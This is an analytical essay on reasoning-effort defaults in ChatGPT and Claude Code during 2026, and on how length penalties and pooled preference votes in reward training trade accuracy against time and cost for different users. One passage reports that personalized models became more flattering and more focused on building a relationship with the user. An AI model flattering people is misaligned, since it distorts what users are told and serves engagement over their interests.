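Users make most of the effort choices themselves with GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT in October 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists Medium and High for Plus subscribers, and Extra High only for Pro, Business and Enterprise. Free and Go users get a Think button for harder questions. Business workspaces still have a setting that lets ChatGPT think longer automatically when a user has selected Instant. On a phone, paying users can also hold down the send button to pick a different model for a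 single message without changing their default.

GPT-6 can also start answering while it continues to think, and add findings later. This shortens the wait for the first words without reducing the thinking, so it could make a higher default effort easier to tolerate. But people might act on the first part of an answer before the model has found a mistake in it.

### Claude Code's default goes down and up again

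Anthropic made a similar cut in Claude Code, its coding agent, and regretted it. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the agent had used high effort by default since Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026. Sometimes the model thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and it avoided the longest waits. It also used up customers' allowances more slowly. On March 4 Anthropic made medium the default.

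Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to find, with notices at startup and a selector on the screen, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, it restored high effort as the default on April 7, saying that users would rather start with more intelligence and lower the effort for simple tasks.

Anthropic reduced thinking on everything to address a small number of very long waits. A limit on the longest runs, a clearer sign that the model was still working, or a button for cutting the thinking short would have been more precise.

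Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that many users felt Anthropic hadn't told them about the change to the default effort. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that a pop-up had announced the change, which he said was a response to complaints about token use. At the time, even users who knew about the change couldn't undo it in the Pro versions of Claude's desktop app and of Cowork, another Anthropic product. Anthropic later extended the effort control to all plans.

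It is hard to say how many of the complaints were about effort, because two other changes affected the same users that spring:

| Period in 2026 | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Medium effort by default | Less thinking, shorter waits |
| March 26 to April 10 | A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| April 16 to April 20 | A prompt limited the length of the model's text | Worse coding |

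Anthropic reversed the default three days before it fixed the bug, so the complaints that persuaded it to do so probably included some about the bug. Nolan quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who found Claude Code sloppy and repetitive even with effort set to max, so the lower default can't explain his experience.

But Anthropic was already looking into complaints in early March, before the bug existed, and one detailed analysis is consistent with a reduction in effort. Nolan attributes it to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. The analysis showed that between late February and early March, Claude went from reading several files before making a change to editing almost immediately. Cherny replied that some of the data had probably been misread because Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning. But file reads can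 be counted without seeing the reasoning, so this wouldn't explain why they dropped. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude makes fewer tool calls at lower effort. Still, if the shift began before March 4, the new default can't be the whole explanation.

### A length limit that made coding worse

The April prompt was meant to save the reader's time. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot, so Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

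A 3% drop on one evaluation among several could easily be chance, but that is less likely when two models show it. The length limit is also a plausible cause, because Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, and an agent may use its notes between tool calls to work out what to do next. Limiting only the final response would have spared the user some reading with less risk to the work.

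### Two ways to use a better model

Anthropic has kept changing its default effort level. In *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*, Anthropic says it raised the default in Claude Code to xhigh, a new level between high and max that it recommends for most coding by agents. The default for the next model was high, which Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* calls the best overall balance of quality and user experience. Claude Opus 5 also defaulted to high, although Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*, presents that model's effort control as an answer to companies' worries about their AI bills.

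Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, has a lower default effort than Opus 5, at medium. Search Engine Journal, citing Anthropic's guide to the model, reports that Anthropic lowered the default because Opus 5.5 at medium effort matches or beats Opus 5 at high effort on coding and knowledge work. A developer who has never set an effort level therefore moves down one level when switching from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists medium as the default for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and high for Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5.

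When a model improves, the provider can use the gain to raise quality or to save time and money. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic kept token use on coding tasks about the same as with Opus 4.7's default and delivered better results. With Opus 5.5, it delivered at least the same results at a lower effort level. Both choices are reasonable, but the Opus 5.5 comparison doesn't show that medium effort is the best default for that model. That depends on how much Opus 5.5 would gain at high effort.

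Suppose that the old model solves 85% of tasks at high effort, and the new one solves 86% at medium and 90% at high. Customers lose nothing by moving to the new model with medium as the default. But high effort would prevent 4 more mistakes per 100 tasks. If a mistake costs $5, that is worth $0.20 per task, or 10 seconds of the engineer's time. If a mistake costs $50, it is worth $2, or 100 seconds. So if high effort takes 30 seconds longer per task, medium is the right default for customers whose mistakes cost $5, but not for those whose mistakes cost $50.

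### What it means when users keep a default

Most Claude Code users kept medium effort, yet Anthropic concluded that users wanted high. Both can be true, because people may leave a setting alone if they don't know it exists or assume the provider has chosen well, among other reasons. Claude Code's users did get several reminders in March and April, which makes their inaction slightly more informative than usual.

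Keeping a default is weak evidence of a preference because most people might have kept the opposite default too. A developer can test this by giving new users medium or high at random. Suppose 15% of the medium group switch to high, while 5% of the high group switch to medium. Then 85% keep medium and 95% keep high, and either figure alone would make its default look popular. If the same kinds of people change settings in both groups, the switches are more useful:

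share who choose for themselves = 15% + 5% = 20%

share of those who prefer high = 15% ÷ 20% = 75%

The remaining 80% have told the developer nothing about their preferences. They may not want the same as the 20%, who probably have more experience and harder tasks. Asking a random sample of users to pick a level, with none preselected, would show what some of the 80% prefer, though they would still need to know what each level does.

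Claude Code had both defaults within a few weeks, but one after the other and with the bug in between, and Anthropic hasn't said what share of users switched under each. In ChatGPT, under 1% of free users picked a reasoning model on a given day, but many of the others probably didn't know they had a choice, so it doesn't follow that they preferred quick answers.

### Complaints, compute and stakes

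Complaints have the opposite weakness, because they come from people who care a lot. Nolan describes the critics of Claude Code as some of its most prolific users. They run long tasks, so they are well placed to notice a decline, but their complaints don't show how well the default suits someone who uses the agent to rename files. Counting complaints isn't enough to judge a default either, because one that slightly annoys nine people and makes the tenth lose a day's work may be a bad one.

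Both companies could be right if their users have different amounts to lose from a wrong answer. A person who asks a free chatbot which film won an award loses little if the answer is wrong. A programmer who spends an extra hour finding a bug that the agent introduced loses $72 at the engineer's rate, well above the $31.50 at which the long answer became her best option. Fast answers would then suit the first person and high effort the second, even if both minded waiting equally. The real accuracy figures will differ, but the same reasoning would apply.

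Both companies also save compute when they lower a default. They pay for all the thinking on free plans, and for all the thinking within the user's allowance on flat subscriptions. Nolan reports widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power, after a series of outages and tighter limits at busy times. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that it degrades its models to cope with demand. The incentive is partly reversed for developers who pay by the token, because a lower default reduces what Anthropic can charge for each request. Anthropic still made medium the default for Opus 5.5, perhaps to attract customers or free up capacity.

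A lower default effort can save the provider money and still be good for users, who get shorter waits and more requests from the same allowance. To check whether it is, the provider can calculate the expected cost of each setting with and without its own compute bill. If medium effort is better only when the bill is included, users are giving up some quality to save the company money. That may be a fair exchange on a free plan, but paying customers could reasonably expect the company to tell them.

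### Checks before the next change

After its review, Anthropic promised broader evaluations, a period of observation and a gradual release for any change that might trade away intelligence. It also promised to test each line of a system prompt separately on each model, and to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code.

The evaluations need enough tasks to detect a small loss. Suppose a model solves 80% of tasks and a change lowers this by 3 percentage points. If the two versions get different tasks, a developer needs about 2,800 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. If both versions attempt the same tasks and their results differ on one in ten, about 870 tasks are enough. A set of 200 tasks will usually miss a loss of this size, so finding no significant drop on such a set is only weak evidence that the change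 did not reduce accuracy.

A gradual release helps most if the developer picks the users at random and keeps some of the rest on the old default throughout. Comparing this month's complaints with last month's can't separate the effects of different changes, which is why Anthropic had trouble telling its three problems apart. The bug would have affected users on both defaults, so a difference between randomly chosen groups would have suggested that effort was the cause. The comparison also has to last long enough for users to notice mistakes. In coding, the developer can track how often people undo the agent's edits, repeat a request or raise the effort level after a failed attempt, and how soon they return.

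The developer should also report results separately for short and long tasks, free and paying users, and occasional and heavy users, because a 10-point loss on one task in ten lowers the overall result by only 1 point. It should report waiting times for the slowest 1% of requests separately too, since those requests made Claude Code appear to freeze.

If groups of users want different things, each can have its own default. Cherny said that Anthropic would test high effort for its Team and Enterprise customers, even though it uses more tokens and takes longer. Defaults could also vary by task, because the same customer may want a quick answer about a command and a careful one about a database migration.

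## Checking whether one reward can serve all users and tasks

A developer who gives different tasks or customers different amounts of thinking should have a reason. One question may deserve more thought than another because thinking helps more there, or because a mistake would do more harm. But a reward can also favor some tasks or users by accident, as a side effect of its formula or of how the developer pooled the votes. The developer can tell these cases apart more easily by first working out what a consistent reward would do.

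### One token price for every task

Suppose a provider has a fixed number of tokens for a batch of tasks, and a mistake costs the same on each. If 1,000 more tokens would add 5 percentage points on one task, and 1,000 fewer would lose only 1 point on another, the provider gains 4 points by moving them. It can keep gaining this way until, on every task that gets any tokens,

gain in accuracy from the next token = λ

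This λ is the penalty per token in the simple training reward. A model trained with that reward does best by stopping at this point, so using a single λ for all tasks makes the best use of the budget. In *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule and call λ a shadow price because it measures how much one more token of budget would add to the total.

Equal prices don't produce equal lengths. In this invented example, the price is 2 points of accuracy per 1,000 tokens, and accuracy rises towards a ceiling as ceiling × (1 − e^(−tokens ÷ s)):

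| Task | Ceiling | s | Tokens at this price | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 500 | 2,300 | 94% |
| Hard | 80% | 5,000 | 10,400 | 70% |
| Nearly impossible | 5% | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |

The hard task gets more than four times as many tokens as the easy one, without any discount, because thinking keeps helping for longer. The nearly impossible task gets none, since even its first 1,000 tokens would add less than 1 point. If the provider divided the same 12,700 tokens equally among the three tasks, it could expect 1.43 correct answers instead of 1.64.

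Real curves of accuracy against length often start flat. When Wan and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, very short attempts nearly always failed. Accuracy then rose sharply with length before levelling off or falling. With a curve like this, the provider also has to check that the total gain in accuracy on a task justifies the total length of the answer, and skip the task if it doesn't.

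Wan and colleagues built a system that predicts how many tokens each question needs and sets its limit to match. With an average of 256 tokens per question, it answered 14.6% of a mixed set of questions correctly, compared with 3.0% when every question had the same limit. With 2,048 tokens, the scores were 22.8% and 21.6%. Setting separate limits therefore helps most when the token budget is very small, and 256 tokens is far less than a current reasoning model would use on such problems.

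*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to a different budget, the number of answers a model samples before taking a majority vote. In its tests, the best allocation gave one sample each to the easiest problems and to those the model couldn't solve, and up to 16 to those in between. A small classifier that imitated this allocation scored 57.5% on MATH problems with 2.73 samples on average, while a random allocation scored 53.4% with 2.98. Tokens may follow this pattern less closely, because longer thinking can sometimes solve a problem on which the model's most common answer is wrong, while a majority vote can't.

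### When some mistakes cost more

Mistakes rarely cost the same. Let v be the cost of a mistake on a task, relative to an ordinary mistake. The provider should now equalize the value of the next token instead of the accuracy it adds:

v × gain in accuracy from the next token = λ

gain in accuracy from the next token = λ ÷ v

If a mistake does ten times as much harm, the assistant should give up only a tenth as much accuracy for the same gain in speed or brevity. A difference in stakes is therefore a good reason for the reward to weigh accuracy against speed and length differently on two tasks.

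Solve-rate scaling changes the length penalty for another reason. It multiplies the penalty by the solve rate, so a prompt that the model solves one time in eight gets an eighth of the full penalty. By the rule above, that is right only if a mistake on this prompt matters eight times as much as one on a prompt the model always solves, and the solve rate doesn't measure how much a mistake matters. Suppose one user asks for the answer to a hard riddle and another asks for a routine conversion of a drug dose. The model usually fails on the riddle and nearly always gets the dose right. Scaling therefore penalizes long thinking lightly on the riddle, where nothing is at stake, and heavily on the dose, where one more check could prevent an injury.

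Wu and colleagues defend penalizing tokens less on hard questions in their account of CODA. They begin with correctness minus λ times a token penalty, using the same λ for all questions. They then assume that, at any given length, a harder question gains at least as much from extra tokens as an easier one. It follows that harder questions deserve longer answers, which they treat as equivalent to penalizing tokens less on those questions.

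The last step is a mistake. With the same per-token penalty for every task, the hard question already gets a longer answer, and at that length the next token is worth exactly λ. Also lowering the penalty for that question makes the answer too long. The assumption is doubtful too. In the invented example, extra tokens help the easy task more than the hard one up to about 1,400 tokens, and they hardly help the nearly impossible task at any length. Wu and colleagues say that CODA doesn't need the assumption to work, and they offer it only as motivation.

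A low solve rate can also mean that the question has no answer. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models wrote more on unanswerable prompts than on answerable ones, while people in a small study put about the same effort into both. The researchers then rewarded several models for working out efficiently whether a prompt contained enough information. The models' reasoning became 44% shorter on average, and they got better at declining to answer. A smaller length penalty for hard prompts could easily encourage models to reason at length about unanswerable questions instead of declining them.

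Solve-rate scaling is easier to defend as a training aid, because it protects practice on problems the model has only begun to solve. On this view, a developer could use the discount early in training, phase it out, and then check the finished model's behavior.

### Three kinds of user

A reward that is consistent across tasks may still suit some users badly. In this invented population of 100 people, 90 are casual users, 8 are engineers like the one in the earlier example, and 2 are lawyers. The fast, medium and long answers have the same accuracies and waits as before, and compute is free.

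| User | Cost of a mistake | Cost of a second | Fast | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | $0.10 | $0.005 | $0.045 | $0.115 | $0.46 |
| Engineer | $5 | $0.02 | $1.56 | $1.15 | $2.30 |
| Lawyer | $100 | $0.05 | $30.15 | $16.00 | $14.50 |

Each group has a different best option, so the outcome depends on how the developer chooses:

| Way of choosing | Answers | Total cost for one question each |
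|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Fast for everyone | $76.83 |
| Lowest total cost with one option | Medium for everyone | $51.55 |
| Each user's own best option | Fast, medium and long | $42.25 |

Moving everyone from fast to medium costs each casual user 7 cents and saves each engineer 41 cents and each lawyer $14.15. About 90% of the savings go to two people. The vote doesn't reflect this because it counts a 7-cent preference and a $14.15 preference equally.

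### What a reward model learns from pooled votes

Even knowing exactly who prefers what wouldn't solve the problem. If a lawyer's mistakes cost $1,000 instead of $100, all 100 people would still rank the three options as they do now, but the long answer would become the cheapest single option, at $268.80 against $321.55 for the medium one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that identical votes can come from populations with very different welfare.

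Votes contain some information about how much people care, because people choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose each person's choice between fast and medium follows the Bradley–Terry formula, where an option's score is minus its cost in dollars. Casual users then pick medium 48% of the time, engineers 60% and lawyers practically always. Medium correctly wins with 50.2% of all votes. But if everyone were ten times as sensitive to cost, casual users would pick medium only 33% of the time, and its share would fall to about 40%, since lawyers already pick it practically every time and couldn't make up the difference.

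Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility can be lost by pooling people's preferences. They scale each person's utility from 0 to 1 and assume that people vote by the Bradley–Terry formula. If each person casts one vote and would choose their best response over their worst 99.3% of the time, every training method has some population for which it achieves only about 40% of the best possible average utility. Ordinary reward-model training has a weaker guarantee than the best method they study. These are worst cases, and a typical population might lose much less. According to research that *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) summarizes, the gap between pooled training and averaging individual choice probabilities depends on how widely preferences vary, so pooling is probably safer for a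 product that only engineers use than for a general assistant.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects people's votes but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the voter's income or how much a mistake would harm them. The paper proves that a reward model trained on votes affected by hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, the average chance that a response beats another one, instead of by their average utility.

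In the three-user example, if everyone always votes for the option with the lower loss for them, fast beats medium 90% of the time and beats long 98% of the time, for an average of 94%. Medium averages 54% and long averages 2%. The reward model therefore ranks fast well above medium, even though the population's loss is 50% higher with fast than with medium.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training on their votes makes the assistant mention it less. This slightly improves the answers for most students, but a few may not learn how they could afford college. They also prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes. The ranking is correct if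 hidden differences affect all responses in the same random way, but differences in stakes don't meet this condition because high stakes favor the more accurate response.

According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), averaging can also erase rare but important preferences and let added near-copies of a response change which one wins. A developer who samples many short responses and few long ones could therefore get a different ranking from one who samples equal numbers of each.

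The same thing happens when raters follow different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, then tested the models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness judgments preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, the one trained only on helpfulness judgments 52.4%, and the one trained on both 25.1%.

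Their remedy is to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. On the combined data, the text explained only 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% on the separate sets, so the method detected a hidden difference without any labels. It could probably also flag prompts where users disagree about length. But it can't show which users want which length, or how much each would lose from getting the wrong one.

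### Asking for amounts instead of votes

A developer can directly measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that people will nearly always choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over one that has it, and a response without dangerous medical advice over one that contains it. The votes look the same, so a reward model can't learn from them which improvement matters more. The researchers therefore asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 answers. This took 6 to 10% longer than collecting votes.

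On new pairs, a model trained on the amounts ranked the right response higher about as often as one trained on votes (51.6% against 51.1%). The gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8% when each pair was weighted by its amount. The model trained on amounts did better on the differences that people cared about and worse on pure matters of style. But the payments were imagined, and the computer-slowdown experiments showed that imagined payments can be far too high.

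Measuring the value of time and accuracy in money also gives richer people more weight. In the example, the lawyer's second is worth ten times the casual user's, but much of that gap may reflect income rather than how much each minds waiting. Someone with little money might offer only $2 to avoid an error in a benefits claim that determines whether they can pay the rent, while someone richer might offer $20 to avoid a typing error in a party invitation.

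Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of that labeller's answers, which removes differences in overall generosity. They set out to represent one developer's preferences, and their method would be a poor way to weigh users fairly against each other. If we divide each person's costs in the three-user example by the standard deviation of those costs, the fast answer becomes the best single option again. The adjustment removes the effect of the lawyers' income and also of their more serious mistakes.

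Another approach values everyone's time equally. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, use the average American wage, $33.54 an hour, to avoid assuming who the user is. This is fairer to people on low wages, but it values an hour of waiting the same whether the user is watching the screen or has left to do something else. The choice of wage matters a great deal, since waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost when they ran GPT-5.6 Terra on command-line tasks.

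Using dollars is much less of a problem when one person weighs her own trade-offs. The engineer's token price is a ratio of her own dollar amounts, so it stays the same if a higher income doubles all of them. Using dollars becomes unfair when a developer adds up different people's amounts to choose one setting for all of them, or when scarce compute goes to whoever would pay most. A developer who must choose a single setting can at least report what each group gains or loses, as well as the total.

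### Giving each user a separate price

People differ in the ratio at which they would trade accuracy for speed or brevity, so the most direct solution is to set that ratio in each request. DeepSeek's effort value works this way, and Sun and colleagues report that Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model similarly, with an adjustable effort value and a penalty per token. Casual users and lawyers can then use the same model with different ratios. Sending the ratio as a separate number is safer than including it in a long description of the user, because Ghate and colleagues found that reward models often miss the relevant statements in such descriptions.

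Current effort settings are only a rough version of this. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 at high effort and 73 at the next level up, where it solved five tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved. Sun and colleagues ran each task only once, and repeated runs on another benchmark suggest that such reversals happen about as often as they would by chance. The evidence on cost is stronger. On software tasks that Sol solved at every level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at the lowest effort to $1.24 at the highest. A consistent token price would make the model stop once it had finished, but these settings act more like a multiplier on spending for every task. A lawyer who chooses high effort for a hard question will overpay if she leaves it on for easy ones.

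An assistant can learn each user's weights from their ratings instead of asking for them. Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model for each person by representing people as blends of shared components and learning each blend from that person's ratings. It did only slightly better than their model trained on everyone's ratings together. Both models also became more flattering and did more to build a relationship with the user. Participants said they would rather be asked for their preferences than have them inferred from chat history or demographics.

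More ratings per person might improve the result, but personal weights would still be limited because the stakes depend on the request as much as on the person. A lawyer may ask about a filing deadline in the morning and for a sandwich recipe at lunch.

That suggests inferring the stakes from the request itself. The closest evidence is about difficulty rather than stakes, and it is mixed. Zhai and colleagues' classifier matched the best allocation more than 91% of the time using simple features such as length and the number of figures in the text, but only on mathematics problems much like those it had trained on. When Sun and colleagues let models choose their own effort level after reading a task's description, the choices were no better overall than random ones.

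Whitfill and Slocum's results give an indirect reason to hope that a model can infer the stakes from text. Their model trained on amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than their model trained on votes, so the text must contain some clues to how much people care. But the labellers were judging other people's conversations and had to guess what was at stake.

As with a router that misjudges difficulty, one kind of wrong guess does more harm than the other. Suppose the system knows only that a request comes from either a casual user or a lawyer. By the figures in the table, fast is best if the chance of a lawyer is below about 0.5%, medium is best up to about 19%, and long is best above that. The system should therefore choose fast only when it is almost certain the stakes are low. If the guess also determines how much compute people get, some will learn to describe every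 request as urgent, so a provider may have to charge for the extra compute or limit it.

### Leaving the choice to the user

Letting each user choose gives the lowest cost in the example, but only because everyone there knows how accurate each option is. Sun and colleagues argue that reasoning effort is a credence good, which buyers can't judge even after buying it, like a car repair that may have been unnecessary. A correct answer at high effort doesn't show whether low effort would have been enough, and few people will run the task again to find out. Users therefore learn less from experience about effort than about most products.

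Choosing an effort level is much easier when the answer can be checked. Sun and colleagues tested a simple method that starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only if the first answer fails. It did at least as well as always using the highest effort, for all eight models on all four benchmarks. The median saving was 25.3% on AIME mathematics problems, 41.5% on graduate-level science questions and 15.5% on software tasks. On Terminal-Bench, Sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6%, while its cost fell by 17.4%. Part of this advantage comes from the second attempt, and a fairer comparison would also allow a retry when always using the highest effort.

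The ladder needs a way to recognize wrong answers, so it works worst for the lawyer, who has the most to lose of the users in the example. The engineer can run her test again, but the lawyer may not find out that a deadline was wrong until she has missed it.

Users could still describe their own needs. The lawyer can say that a mistake would be serious and that she can wait ten minutes, even if she doesn't know what a high effort setting does. The system can turn her answer into a penalty per token, and the model can then decide how much thinking the question justifies under that penalty. None of the studies tests this combination, but users would not have to guess how much thinking a question needs, and the model would not have to guess how serious a mistake would be or how long the user can wait.

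### Auditing the price of accuracy

A developer can check a reward by expressing it as the number of percentage points of accuracy that it demands for 1,000 more tokens. The first step is to calculate what users' own costs would justify:

justified price = cost of 1,000 tokens in waiting and compute ÷ cost of a mistake

At 50 tokens a second and $50 per million tokens, the invented users come out as follows:

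| User | Cost of 1,000 tokens | Cost of a mistake | Justified price per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | $0.15 | $0.10 | 150 points |
| Engineer | $0.45 | $5 | 9 points |
| Lawyer | $1.05 | $100 | 1.05 points |

For the casual user, another 1,000 tokens can never be worthwhile, because accuracy can't rise by more than 100 points.

The second step is to find the price that the reward actually demands on each kind of task. If every attempt loses λ per token, it is simply 1,000 × λ. If only correct answers pay the penalty, the model pays only when it is right, so the calculation becomes:

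price demanded = share correct × deduction for 1,000 more tokens ÷ reward for a correct answer

CODA compares each answer's length with the typical length and spread of the model's other attempts at the same prompt. Suppose lengths have a standard deviation of 200 tokens on an easy prompt and 2,000 on a hard one. With Wu and colleagues' published settings, the length penalty for an average-length answer to an easy prompt with a 90% solve rate is about 14 points per 1,000 tokens. The penalty is zero at a 50% solve rate and slightly negative at 12.5%, where the reward increases with length. No difference in stakes can justify a zero or negative penalty as long as tokens take anyone's time or money.

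The third step is to measure what the extra tokens buy after training, since a model may not respond to the reward exactly as the formula implies. Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without a standard length penalty. The last column gives the accuracy lost for each 1,000 tokens saved:

| Test | No penalty | With penalty | Points lost per 1,000 tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
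| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.5%, 825 tokens | 92.5%, 391 tokens | 0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.1%, 3,399 tokens | 47.0%, 2,002 tokens | 0.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 87.8%, 2,270 tokens | 87.5%, 1,801 tokens | 0.6 |
| AMC 2023 (competition problems) | 72.2%, 5,022 tokens | 70.0%, 3,837 tokens | 1.9 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 29.6%, 8,077 tokens | 25.4%, 7,327 tokens | 5.6 |

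If these were the engineer's tasks, she should accept the penalty on every row, because accuracy always falls by less than the 9 points she would give up per 1,000 tokens saved. The lawyer should accept it on the first three rows and reject it on the last two. CODA kept its accuracy on AIME 2024 at 29.6% with 8,023 tokens, which suits the lawyer better than the engineer. Whether the standard penalty made the model better or worse depends on the user.

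These figures are rough. The 4.2-point loss on AIME 2024 is little more than one of its 30 problems, and on AIME 2025 the loss was only 1.1 points per 1,000 tokens cut. A low figure also doesn't show that the reward allows only a small loss of accuracy for each token saved, because the model may have cut tokens that added nothing to accuracy. To find how large a loss the reward allows, a developer also needs a version of the model with slightly shorter answers, to see how much accuracy the remaining tokens add.

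Some of those useless tokens come from the way a model reasons. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrote "Wait" early in its reasoning and caught a misreading, then wrote it again later and wasted 700 tokens rechecking a step it had already confirmed. The researchers trained models to keep the useful parts of their reasoning, which shortened an 8-billion-parameter model's answers from 6,252 to 1,476 tokens without lowering average accuracy. The test cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, which probably put the original model, whose answers were longer, at a disadvantage. Training can also change the accuracy curve, so a developer needs to repeat the audit after each round.

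The last step is to compare the accuracy gains that the reward requires for extra tokens on different tasks, and check whether stakes explain the differences. If the reward requires a gain of 10 points per 1,000 tokens on medical questions and 1 point on puzzles, it treats a wrong puzzle answer as ten times as bad as a wrong medical one, assuming that time and compute matter equally in both. This is backwards, and a developer can see that without knowing the exact stakes. The audit should also cover user groups separately. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that a guarantee about a population's average welfare doesn't extend to the groups within it.

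When the three user groups share one reward based on average costs, the length penalty is about 7.7 points per 1,000 tokens. That is close to the engineer's 9, but about a twentieth of what the casual user's costs justify and seven times what the lawyer's justify. Correcting length bias or choosing a better penalty formula won't close gaps that large. The developer needs either a separate penalty for each group or a good reason to make one group accept a penalty that suits another.
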